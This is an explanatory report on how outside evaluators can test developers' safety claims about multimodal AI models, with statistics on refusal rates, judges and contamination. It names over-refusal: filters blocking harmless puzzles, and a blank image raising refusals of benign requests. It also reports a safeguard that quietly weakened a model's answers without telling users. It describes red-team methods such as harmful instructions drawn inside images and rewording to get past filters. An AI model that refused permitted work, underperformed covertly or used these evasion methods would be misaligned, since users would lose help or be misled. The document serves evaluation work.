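# Verifying developers' safety claims about released multimodal models

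## Released multimodal models, their safety claims and what outsiders can see

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, most often text and images. For example, a person can ask it about a photograph, or describe a picture and get one back. Companies that release such models usually publish a system card, a document that reports the safety tests they ran and the safeguards they built (Google calls it a "model card"). A safety claim is a developer's public statement about how a released system behaves, or why. For example, a developer may claim that its system refuses to make sexual images of real people, or that it withstands attempts to trick it. Academics, government institutes and journalists who want to check such a claim can rarely see the training data or how the safeguards work. Most of them can only send inputs and examine the outputs,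 as any customer can.

Suppose an evaluator uploads a photograph of a politician and asks an image generator to edit it so that the politician appears to lie injured in the street. The service replies only that it cannot help with that. The evaluator has learned that the request failed this time, but not why. The image model may have been trained to decline such requests, or a separate program may have blocked the typed words. A check may also have rejected the uploaded photograph or the finished picture. Rephrasing the request might work if a program blocked the wording, but would change little if the final check rejected the picture.

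Paying developers run into the same difficulty. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a post on a Google developer forum, TKR_Josh described turning off every adjustable safety filter on Google's image model and still getting stock refusals, sometimes after the model had replied in text that it would make the picture. TKR_Josh asked whether this was a bug or intentional, and someone guessed in reply that it had to do with copyrighted images.

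### How a system handles a request

OpenAI has described the route of a request through its ChatGPT image generator in some detail. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out in April, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) followed in September. In version 2.5 the steps are these:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy before the image model receives anything. If it finds a violation, the system refuses. In version 2.0, classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories such as "allowed" and "violating") did this job.
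2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and images on their way into the image generator, and can stop the process.
3. The image model makes the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model inspects the finished picture and blocks it if it violates policy. Otherwise the user sees it.
5. Automated systems and human reviewers later search conversations for signs of biological misuse. Where they find a continuing pattern, OpenAI in some cases suspends the account.

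A safety layer is any part of the system that can stop a harmful output. Steps 1 and 2 are input filters, step 3 includes trained refusal inside the model, step 4 is an output filter, and step 5 is an account-level limit. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. On prompts written to break the policy, 6.7% of the images from the thinking mode broke it, compared with 22.0% from the ordinary mode.

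A system that accepts pictures needs to check them as well as the typed words, because the request can be inside the picture. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of refusals in models that read images, always uses the typed prompt "Describe the image." and puts the actual instruction in the image as drawn text. A filter that checked only the typed words would flag none of the items in the test.

Other developers arrange their layers differently. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists input filters, training on examples of correct refusals, and a fixed system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every user's message. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* distinguishes filters that customers can adjust from those they cannot, which the forum poster may have run into. When Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8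 answers it instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests and far below Mythos 5, although Anthropic states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model.

Users learn of some of these interventions but not others. They are notified when Fable 5's main cybersecurity and biology filters act, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to another safeguard in the system card that, without notifying users, made the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models. An evaluator who ran into that safeguard could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

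One safety layer can also hide another's failure from outsiders. For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader found that 685 of them violated policy. OpenAI calculated that the prompt check alone would have caught 529 of the 685 (77.2%), the image check alone 598 (87.3%), and the two together 658 (96.1%), leaving 27 that a user would have seen. If the image check had failed entirely, 156 would have reached the user, but an outsider would still have seen refusals for the other 529. Outsiders cannot repeat this measurement, because a request that the prompt check refuses never produces an image for the image check to examine.

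### What developers disclose

The April card discloses a fair amount by industry standards. OpenAI reports the number of images, the catch rate of each layer and the grading method, which is a consensus of ten automated judgements per image. It omits the test prompts, so nobody else can run the test, and the filters' thresholds, meaning how confident a filter must be before it blocks. The card also has no section on training data, so readers cannot learn which harmful prompts, if any, OpenAI used to train the image model or the safety reasoning model.

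OpenAI's September card adds one paragraph on training data, which names broad sources: the public internet, material from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It also breaks the results down by type of harm. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models that the card covers, 77.0% of adversarial prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The card no longer gives the catch rate for each layer or the number of prompts.

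A reader can work out part of that number from the published percentages. In the extremism category, every percentage fits a set of 39 prompts and no smaller set. The card's 0.00% unsafe rate for extremism may therefore be based on 39 attempts. If it is, the result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. The two cards also differ on the older product, Images 2.0. By the April figures, 0.9% of attempts in its ordinary mode ended in an undetected violating image. In September, OpenAI used an unsafe rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0 as the baseline for the new models. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed in between, but OpenAI does not explain the difference and a reader cannot work it out.

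Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, gives outsiders less information in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), an August card for a model that reads text, images, audio and video. The card reports automated safety results only as changes from the previous model. Violations rose by 1.17 percentage points in text conversations, and the entry for questions about images is "No change". Without the starting rate, outsiders can't tell whether that means one violation in a thousand answers or one in ten. For training data, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. The card for the company's image generator, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), refers them to *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which in turn refers them to *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). An earlier card, for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes the data for the later stages of training as "vetted instruction tuning data"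 with paired instructions and responses, plus data on human preferences and tool use. That description is too general to show whether the data included jailbreak prompts.

Google has disclosed more about some models than others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on model training, safeguards, account enforcement and robustness to jailbreaks. In the spring of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, after promising governments that it would publish such information.

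Google DeepMind also releases open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds) anyone can download. *Gemma 4 31B* is the model card for one that reads text and images. In it, the developer states that it tested the Gemma 4 models without safety filters and found "minimal policy violations", but gives no figure. The card describes the training data by category (web documents, code, mathematics and images). It is less detailed than either OpenAI card, but an outside evaluator can download the model and count violations without safety filters.

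### Levels of access

What an evaluator can establish depends on what the developer lets the evaluator reach. Four levels matter for the tests in later sections.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Send text and images; read the replies | Which layer acted, and how close the decision was |
| Output probabilities | Also see how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text | The model's internal workings; the filters' own scores |
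| Weights | Run the model on private hardware, examine its internal activity, train it further | The training data; the filters and account rules of any hosted service |
| Documents and internal records | Read training data, code, logs and unpublished test results | Whatever the developer does not hand over |

Papers use the names for these levels inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts output probabilities as "grey-box" access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the same term means access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and records of tool use, without the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls training data, documents and logs "outside-the-box" access and treats it as separate from the other levels, which build on one another. The separation is useful because an evaluator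 can have the weights but no documents, as everyone who downloads Gemma 4 does. Access to the largest commercial models is often black-box only and at the developer's discretion, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for more access.

With released weights, evaluators can answer some questions that they cannot answer through black-box access. They can fix the settings and repeat a test on a model that nobody can alter between runs. They can also compare Gemma 4 before and after it was trained to follow instructions, because Google DeepMind published both versions. If the earlier version answers a harmful request and the later one refuses, the later training produced the refusal. However, the weights do not list the training examples responsible, and inferring those examples from the model's behaviour is hard.

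The weights also don't show which safeguards other companies add to the products they build on them. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that both read and generate images, found no sign of working safety filters in any of the open models it covered. Google publishes a separate image-safety classifier, documented in the *ShieldGemma model card*, but whoever deploys a Gemma model decides whether to add it. A test of the weights alone may therefore be accurate for a product without such a filter but overstate the risk of a product that has one.

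### Refusals, judges and success rates

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a model give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a multimodal system, it may be text, an image or a combination. A refusal is a response that withholds what the user asked for. *UniSAFE* separates system-level refusals, in which the service returns an error or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, in which the model declines in words. Evaluators need to know which kind they are counting. *UniSAFE* detects model-level refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of the reply.

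Some refusals have nothing to do with safety. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies questions that the accompanying image cannot answer, and separately counts replies that decline for lack of visual evidence. It also marks replies that contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer, which a search for stock phrases could easily misclassify. Content filters can also distort test results. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark whose questions are embedded in stories, a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that the model answered, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The same pattern of blocks would put this model near the bottom of an ability test that counts blocks as wrong answers, but near the top of a safety test, even though the filter was stopping harmless puzzles.

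When the system does answer, somebody has to decide whether the answer is harmful. That person or model is the judge. OpenAI acknowledges in the September card that its automated labels may contain errors, and at an unsafe rate near 1% a few wrong labels can noticeably change the result. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that the judge counts as having produced a harmful answer:

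attack success rate = harmful answers, according to the judge ÷ adversarial attempts

Studies differ in what they count as an attempt. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 prompts ten times each, and 40 of the 1,000 tries succeed, spread over 25 prompts. The success rate is 4% per try and 25% per prompt. Both are correct, but the per-prompt rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience.

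The denominator matters just as much in the developers' own figures. The 27 images that escaped both layers of Images 2.0 were 3.9% of the violating images and 0.9% of all attempts. In thinking mode, the layers missed 12.5% of the violating images, but these were only 0.8% of all attempts because the model had made fewer violating images. The percentage of violating images missed shows how good the filters are, while the percentage of all attempts shows how often an attack gets through.

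### Why developers train on jailbreak prompts

A developer that learns of a working jailbreak prompt has good reason to train its model against it, since leaving a known vulnerability unfixed would be negligent. A model trained on many attacks may also learn what they have in common and refuse new ones. Developers can improve filters by retraining them too. After launch, Anthropic wrote new training data for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it to let more harmless requests through while still catching dangerous ones.

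The same practice can inflate a score. Suppose researchers publish 200 jailbreak prompts and a developer trains a model on them, which cuts their success rate to almost zero. That rate is a fair measure of the model's resistance if the model has learned the general pattern, but it doesn't measure resistance to new prompts if the model has only learned to recognise those 200. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in training data is called contamination. How much it matters depends on what the developer claims. "This release blocks the published attacks" is true in either case, but "this release resists jailbreaks" needs evidence from prompts that the model wasn't trained on.

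Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. OpenAI says its training data includes information from its users, some of whom try jailbreak prompts, and it does not state whether it removes those conversations. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores developers on disclosure, gave Google zero in its *Google Transparency Report* for identifying the usage data it trains on. A developer can also train a filter on published prompts without training the model behind it on them. In both image cards, OpenAI mentions new training for its safety classifier "to address the feedback we've collected". If that feedback included a public list of attacks, the service would refuse every item on the list even if the image model had not been trained on any of them.

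## Which safety claims can be tested from outside

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers a fast ChatGPT model released in May. In it, OpenAI gives the share of answers that broke no policy, calls the model comparable to its predecessor on most tests, credits automated monitors with raising some scores, and describes one test set as "uncontaminated". An outsider would need different evidence to check each claim, and black-box access can't always provide it.

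Most safety claims belong to one of five kinds:

| Kind of claim | What can refute it | What can support it | What black-box tests leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal: "the system blocks X" | One reproducible failure | Many varied attempts without a failure | Whether some untried input would work |
| Rate: "99% of answers were safe" | A clearly lower rate on a random sample of the same kind of prompts | A similar rate on such a sample | The score on a test that the developer has not published |
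| Comparative: "more robust than its predecessor" | The older model doing as well or better under equal conditions | The newer model doing clearly better under equal conditions | Attacks and subjects outside the test |
| Causal: "safer because of new training" | No improvement to explain | An improvement, though other causes could also produce one | Which change caused it |
| Training data: "not trained on the test" | The model reciting test items it could not have met elsewhere | Very little, since a model may not recite what it trained on | What the data contained |

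### Universal claims

If a developer says that its image generator blocks sexual pictures of real people, an evaluator can refute the claim by getting it to produce one such picture, no matter how many attempts that takes or how contrived the prompt is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises many uses of attack success rates but accepts adversarial testing as a kind of "existence proof" that a system can misbehave.

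The evaluator should still repeat the test, because the same prompt can get different answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, under 20 configurations for each prompt and found that a single run disagreed with the majority result for about 7.5% of prompts. Answers can vary even when the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's word choice) is set to zero. At that setting, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) still recorded a failure rate of about 5.5%. A failure that recurs only once in 50 tries still refutes a universal claim, provided the evaluator has kept the exact input, date, product and model version. Testers also tested xAI's Grok again after the company had announced a fix.

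Developers often word their claims so that one failure does not refute them. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI describes a safeguard as "intended to prevent graphic erotic content from reaching users". An explicit answer in ChatGPT would show that the safeguard failed once, but OpenAI could still have intended it to work. An evaluator therefore needs to determine before testing whether the developer has promised a result or only described a purpose.

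### What a run without failures shows

A test without failures can put an upper limit on how often a model fails, but it cannot prove that the model never does. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 requests at random from all those a service received in a week and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n trials without a failure is 3/n. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

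Ruling out rare harms takes far larger samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. At the same confidence level, a model with no failures on AdvBench could still fail on up to 0.57% of such requests, or about one in 174. That limit is too high to be reassuring if a failure means providing a usable weapon design.

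These figures assume random, independent trials, but most adversarial tests are neither random nor independent. If an evaluator picks 300 attacks by hand and the model resists them all, the result puts no limit on the model's failure rate in ordinary use, or against a more inventive attacker, unless there is reason to think the hand-picked prompts resemble the others. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

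Prompts that share a template are not independent. If 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template are only weakly correlated (0.1), the standard correction counts them as about 88 independent prompts. The limit then rises from 1% to over 3%. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, because a new trial must start with nothing carried over.

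Hand-picked attacks can still be informative if the evaluator knows how well they work on other systems. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a failure against a new system is nine times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, the evaluator would learn nothing from a failure. Running the same attacks on a model with a known weakness is therefore worthwhile, even though the developer's claim is about a different model.

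### A rate claim: image inputs in GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on disallowed requests that combine text with an image. Its metric, not_unsafe, is the share of outputs that did not break the relevant OpenAI policy. The model scored 0.979 on hate, 0.969 on extremism, 0.982 on self-harm and 0.990 on erotic content, so between 1% and about 3% of outputs broke the policy, depending on the category.

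The card does not state how many prompts the image test contained, so readers cannot work out the margin of error. If, hypothetically, the 0.982 score came from 500 prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 96.6% to 99.2%; with 5,000, it would run from about 97.8% to 98.6%. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in all four categories. OpenAI calls the two "on par" and says the declines have low statistical significance, but nobody else can repeat the calculation without the counts. Kaur reviewed nine developers' documents and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

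To reproduce OpenAI's figure of 0.982, an outsider would need its prompts and images, its grader, the grading instructions and the model's settings. They might also need the model without its filters, because OpenAI states in the card's section on text prompts that it runs its evaluations without system-level safeguards. An outsider could instead test the model on 1,000 new image prompts about self-harm and get a sound result for those prompts. But a result of 90% safe answers would not contradict OpenAI's figure, nor would 99% confirm it, because the new prompts might be harder or easier than OpenAI's.

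OpenAI's own later results show how much can depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, lists new scores for the older models:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Extremism | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Self-harm | 0.993 | 0.871 | 0.982 | 0.868 |
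| Erotic content | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.984 |

For GPT-5.5 Instant, the reported share of unsafe answers on self-harm rose from 1.8% in May to 13.2% in a later card. It rose by about as much for GPT-5.3 Instant, which suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts or the grading and that the models stayed much the same. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. A buyer who relied on the May figure could not have found out that a different version of the test would give a failure rate seven times as high.

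Outside checks work well when a test is public. Epoch AI, a research group, ran its own evaluations on GPQA, a published set of hard science questions, and found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own. This shows that developers can be accurate about their scores, but readers have to take the image-input results on trust.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A measured rate also depends on the judge. In an earlier addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI said that language models do the grading for the same metric on text prompts. Such judges make two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe how often they avoid them. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags as harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that the judge correctly passes. If both are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate from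 the observed one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed rate is the share of all answers that the judge flagged. The true rate is the share that were harmful by the standard the evaluator treats as correct, usually careful human review.

In a made-up case, a system gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful, so the true rate is 1%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 90 of the harmful answers and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The observed rate is 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. The formula gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 ÷ 0.88 = 1%.

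When harm is rare, false alarms affect the observed rate much more than misses do, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. In the example, raising the judge's sensitivity to 100% would move the observed rate only from 2.9% to 3.0%, while raising its specificity to 100% would lower it to 0.9%.

An evaluator has to estimate both numbers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which people label a separate set of answers and the evaluator compares the judge's verdicts with theirs. The confidence interval for the corrected rate should then include the uncertainty from this set as well as from the main test. The uncertainty from the labelled set can be large. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 4 of 200 answers that people have labelled harmless. The best estimate of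 specificity is 98%, but anything from about 95% to 99.5% is plausible. The observed rate of 2.9% corrects to 2.1% if specificity is 99%, but to slightly less than zero if it is 97%.

A negative result usually means that chance or a wrong estimate of specificity has pushed the observed rate below the judge's assumed false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is a reasonable estimate but not evidence that no harmful answers occurred. The formula also becomes unstable when the judge is inaccurate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by five.

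An automated judge that misses most failures can make a system appear to have none. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle customer transactions. The paper concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge is "uninformative about true prevalence". Even if the 20% figure were exact and the judge raised no false alarms, 300 clean verdicts would put an upper bound of about 5% on the true failure rate, compared with 1% for a judge that caught every failure.

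Outside evaluators can measure their own grader's errors, but they can't measure those of OpenAI's grader without the answers it graded. The May card's results imply that 1.8% of self-harm answers were unsafe. If the grader wrongly flagged that share of harmless answers, all of those results could be false alarms. If it missed half of the harmful answers and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 3.6%.

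### Comparative claims

An outsider can test a claim that one model is safer than another without the developer's prompts, by giving both models any fair test. A fair test uses the same prompts, the same number of attempts and a judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts per prompt and its rival had one. With 392 attempts, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once on 98% of prompts. They also constructed a case in which two systems both fail on half of the attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

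The sample must also be large enough to detect a difference. According to Futurism, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 63 of 120 responses from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from its predecessor, GPT-4o. The center's chief executive concluded that OpenAI had promised greater safety but delivered an upgrade that "generates even more potential harm". If the responses are independent, two equally unsafe models would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The result doesn't support a claim that GPT-5 was safer on these prompts, but it's weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. Far more data is needed when failures are rare. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

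OpenAI replied that the group had used the API, which lets other companies' software use a model, and that the ChatGPT app has extra protections. That reply is fair if OpenAI's claim was about the app, but the finding still holds for products that other companies build on the API.

### Why outputs do not identify a cause

A causal claim goes further than a comparison, because it says which change made a system safer. OpenAI, for example, attributes GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rates to its robustness training. An outsider may be able to confirm that a new release refuses more attacks. The difficulty in going from there to the cause can be set out in steps:

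1. A request passes through several safety layers, and the user sees only the final response.
2. More than one layer can stop the same request, and the user may get the same refusal whichever one acts.
3. Two systems with different layers can therefore respond identically to every prompt in a test. One may have a well-trained model and weak filters, while the other has a poorly trained model and strict filters.
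4. If both systems would have produced the observed responses, those responses give no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.
5. Outputs alone therefore do not identify the layer that produced a refusal, or the change that made refusals more common.

The argument is weakest at step 2, because a filter's refusal sometimes does differ from the model's. An instant error message suggests a filter, whereas a refusal that discusses the details of the request suggests the model. These are only clues, because a developer can word a filter's refusal however it chooses.

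Final responses can hide large differences between the underlying models, as OpenAI's biological-safety results for GPT-5.5 Instant show. On OpenAI's hardest synthetic prompts, the model alone gave an acceptable response 48.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the older GPT-5.4 Thinking. With the automated monitors switched on, the scores were 92.3% and 97.4%. A user of the finished products would have seen a gap of about five percentage points instead of 41. OpenAI could attribute 44 points of the newer system's score to its monitors because it could run the model with and without them.

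Open weights let outsiders do part of the same experiment. They can run a model with no filters, add one filter at a time, and measure the change. They can also take an early version of the model, train one copy on jailbreak prompts and another on harmless text, and compare how often each refuses. If only the first copy refuses more often than before, that kind of training can produce the effect. This doesn't prove that the developer's training produced it, because the developer may have used different data or made several changes at once.

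For closed models, the nearest substitute is to send the same prompts to the app and to the API. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*, a 2026 Canadian study, did this for several companies. Attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 67% through the website, so the website appeared to add no protection. Meta AI's consumer product let through 5% of attacks, which the audit attributed to a classifier that blocks requests before the model responds. Anthropic's model let through 2% without a consumer product around it.

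Comparing the app with the API isolates the app's extra layers only if both use the same model. That is often uncertain, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy cautions that the effect is "not always easy to read", giving ChatGPT as its example. In its reply about GPT-5, OpenAI mentioned routing some ChatGPT conversations to safer models, so the app and the API may be running different models on the same prompt. A difference between them still shows that a test of one can't replace a test of the other. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in moderation between the app and the API for both Gemini and ChatGPT. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that safety seen in an app extends to the API.

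### Claims about training data

OpenAI wrote a test set of biology questions with a partner, Gryphon Scientific. It calls the set "uncontaminated" because, it says, the set was made in-house and has never been published. If so, the model can't have picked up the questions from the public internet. Copies could still have reached the training data through sources such as internal documents or logs of earlier tests, and only OpenAI can search for them. Outsiders don't have the questions, so they can't check whether the model recognises them.

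An evaluator can look for signs that a model was trained on a published test. If the model completes a long, distinctive test item word for word, it was probably trained on a copy. A model that can't may still have been trained on the item. Refusing a known jailbreak prompt is weaker evidence that the model was trained on that prompt, since a filter or training on similar prompts could also explain the refusal.

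### From a test result to a safety conclusion

A developer's results can be accurate and still fail to support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) makes this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached its high-risk threshold. The company did not explain how the scores supported this conclusion or what score would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the results with human performance. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant.

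Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once the company allowed for several attempts.

One reader who commented on *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that Anthropic's very high thresholds were "reasonably defensible" because models did much better on tests than in real work, partly because they lacked long-term memory. The reader agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem. The reader may be right about the thresholds, but outsiders can't judge that until Anthropic gives its own reasons.

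Later cards partly address the criticism. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI defines high cybersecurity capability, lists the three skills it requires and gives a test for each. It explains why excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient", and it includes expert scores for comparison on its biology tests. OpenAI also treats the model as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, so its case for safety no longer depends on showing that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Stein-Perlman had already noted this change in August 2025, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

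With its monitors on, GPT-5.5 Instant still failed on 7.7% of the hardest biological prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say what failure rate would have stopped the release. The card is also inconsistent about whether the model could speed up AI research. OpenAI says that evaluations of the final versions "indicate" no plausible chance of reaching its high threshold, but elsewhere says it did not run those evaluations because GPT-5.5 Instant is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Stein-Perlman had objected to similar reasoning from Anthropic, arguing that a model can be weaker than another and still be dangerous.

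OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. Six days after publication, OpenAI added to its discussion of alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

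## Comparing text with images and one release with the next

Black-box access is enough for two controlled comparisons that don't depend on a developer's unpublished prompts. An evaluator can send a model the same request as typed text and again with an image, and count how often each version gets a harmful answer. An evaluator can also send one set of prompts to a model and later to its successor. Neither comparison holds everything fixed:

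| Comparison | What the evaluator can hold fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same request as text and with an image | The model, the harmful aim, the judge and the date | The exact wording; whether the model can read or recognise the image; the effect of having any image at all; which filters inspect the input |
| Same prompts on successive releases | The prompts and the scoring rules | The people who judge the answers; the filters around the model; whether the newer model has trained on the prompts |

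### The same request with and without an image

Appen has published results from both comparisons. The company sells data and annotation services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models need more human testing. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) reported the first round. Appen recruited 26 red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. They wrote 363 prompts that combined text with an image, plus a text-only equivalent of each, for a total of 726. The prompts sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour.

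In May and June 2025, Appen sent the prompts through APIs to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. Seventeen raters scored the 2,904 answers from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt had included an image. They produced 47,408 ratings.

Overall, text-only prompts were slightly more effective, with an attack success rate of 35% compared with 31% for prompts with images. Ford and colleagues had expected images to make attacks more effective. The results differed a great deal between models. GPT-4o's rate was 30% for text and 8% with images, while Qwen VL Plus's was 32% for text and 45% with images.

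These figures are weaker evidence about harm hidden in images than they seem, because most of the comparison tests whether adding a picture changes the answer to a harmful typed request. In 211 of the 363 pairs, the harmful words were typed in both versions and the image was harmless. Only the remaining pairs test whether a model detects harm in the picture. Of these, 89 moved the harmful text into the image and 63 combined a harmful image with harmless text.

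The text and image versions of a request also can't always match exactly. In one pair, which asks for a pop singer's home address, the text version names her, while the image version refers to "the person in this picture". A model that declines to identify people from photographs would refuse the image version for that reason alone, and the refusal would count as resistance to the attack.

### The effect of a blank image

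Adding a blank image to a text request can change whether a model refuses it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, none of which mention an image. They tested 17 open-weight models in 22 settings, running the models that can reason before answering with reasoning both on and off. The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7.

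The changes could be large. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests when given text alone and 29.3% when a blank image was added. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect in most settings, but neutral filler text of the same length mostly did not. The team did not test hosted products or filters, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues needed the harmless requests to interpret the result. A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising harm, or it may simply be refusing more of everything. They separated these possibilities with two numbers from signal detection theory, a method for studying yes-or-no decisions. H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes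 0 and 84% becomes about 1):

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher separation means the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower threshold means it refuses more readily. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives a separation of about 1.54 and a threshold of about −0.52. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% of the harmful requests and 74.1% of the harmless ones, and the separation fell to about 1.21 and the threshold to about −1.25. An evaluator who had sent only the harmful requests would have recorded an improvement of almost seven percentage points and missed the 34-point rise in refusals of harmless requests.

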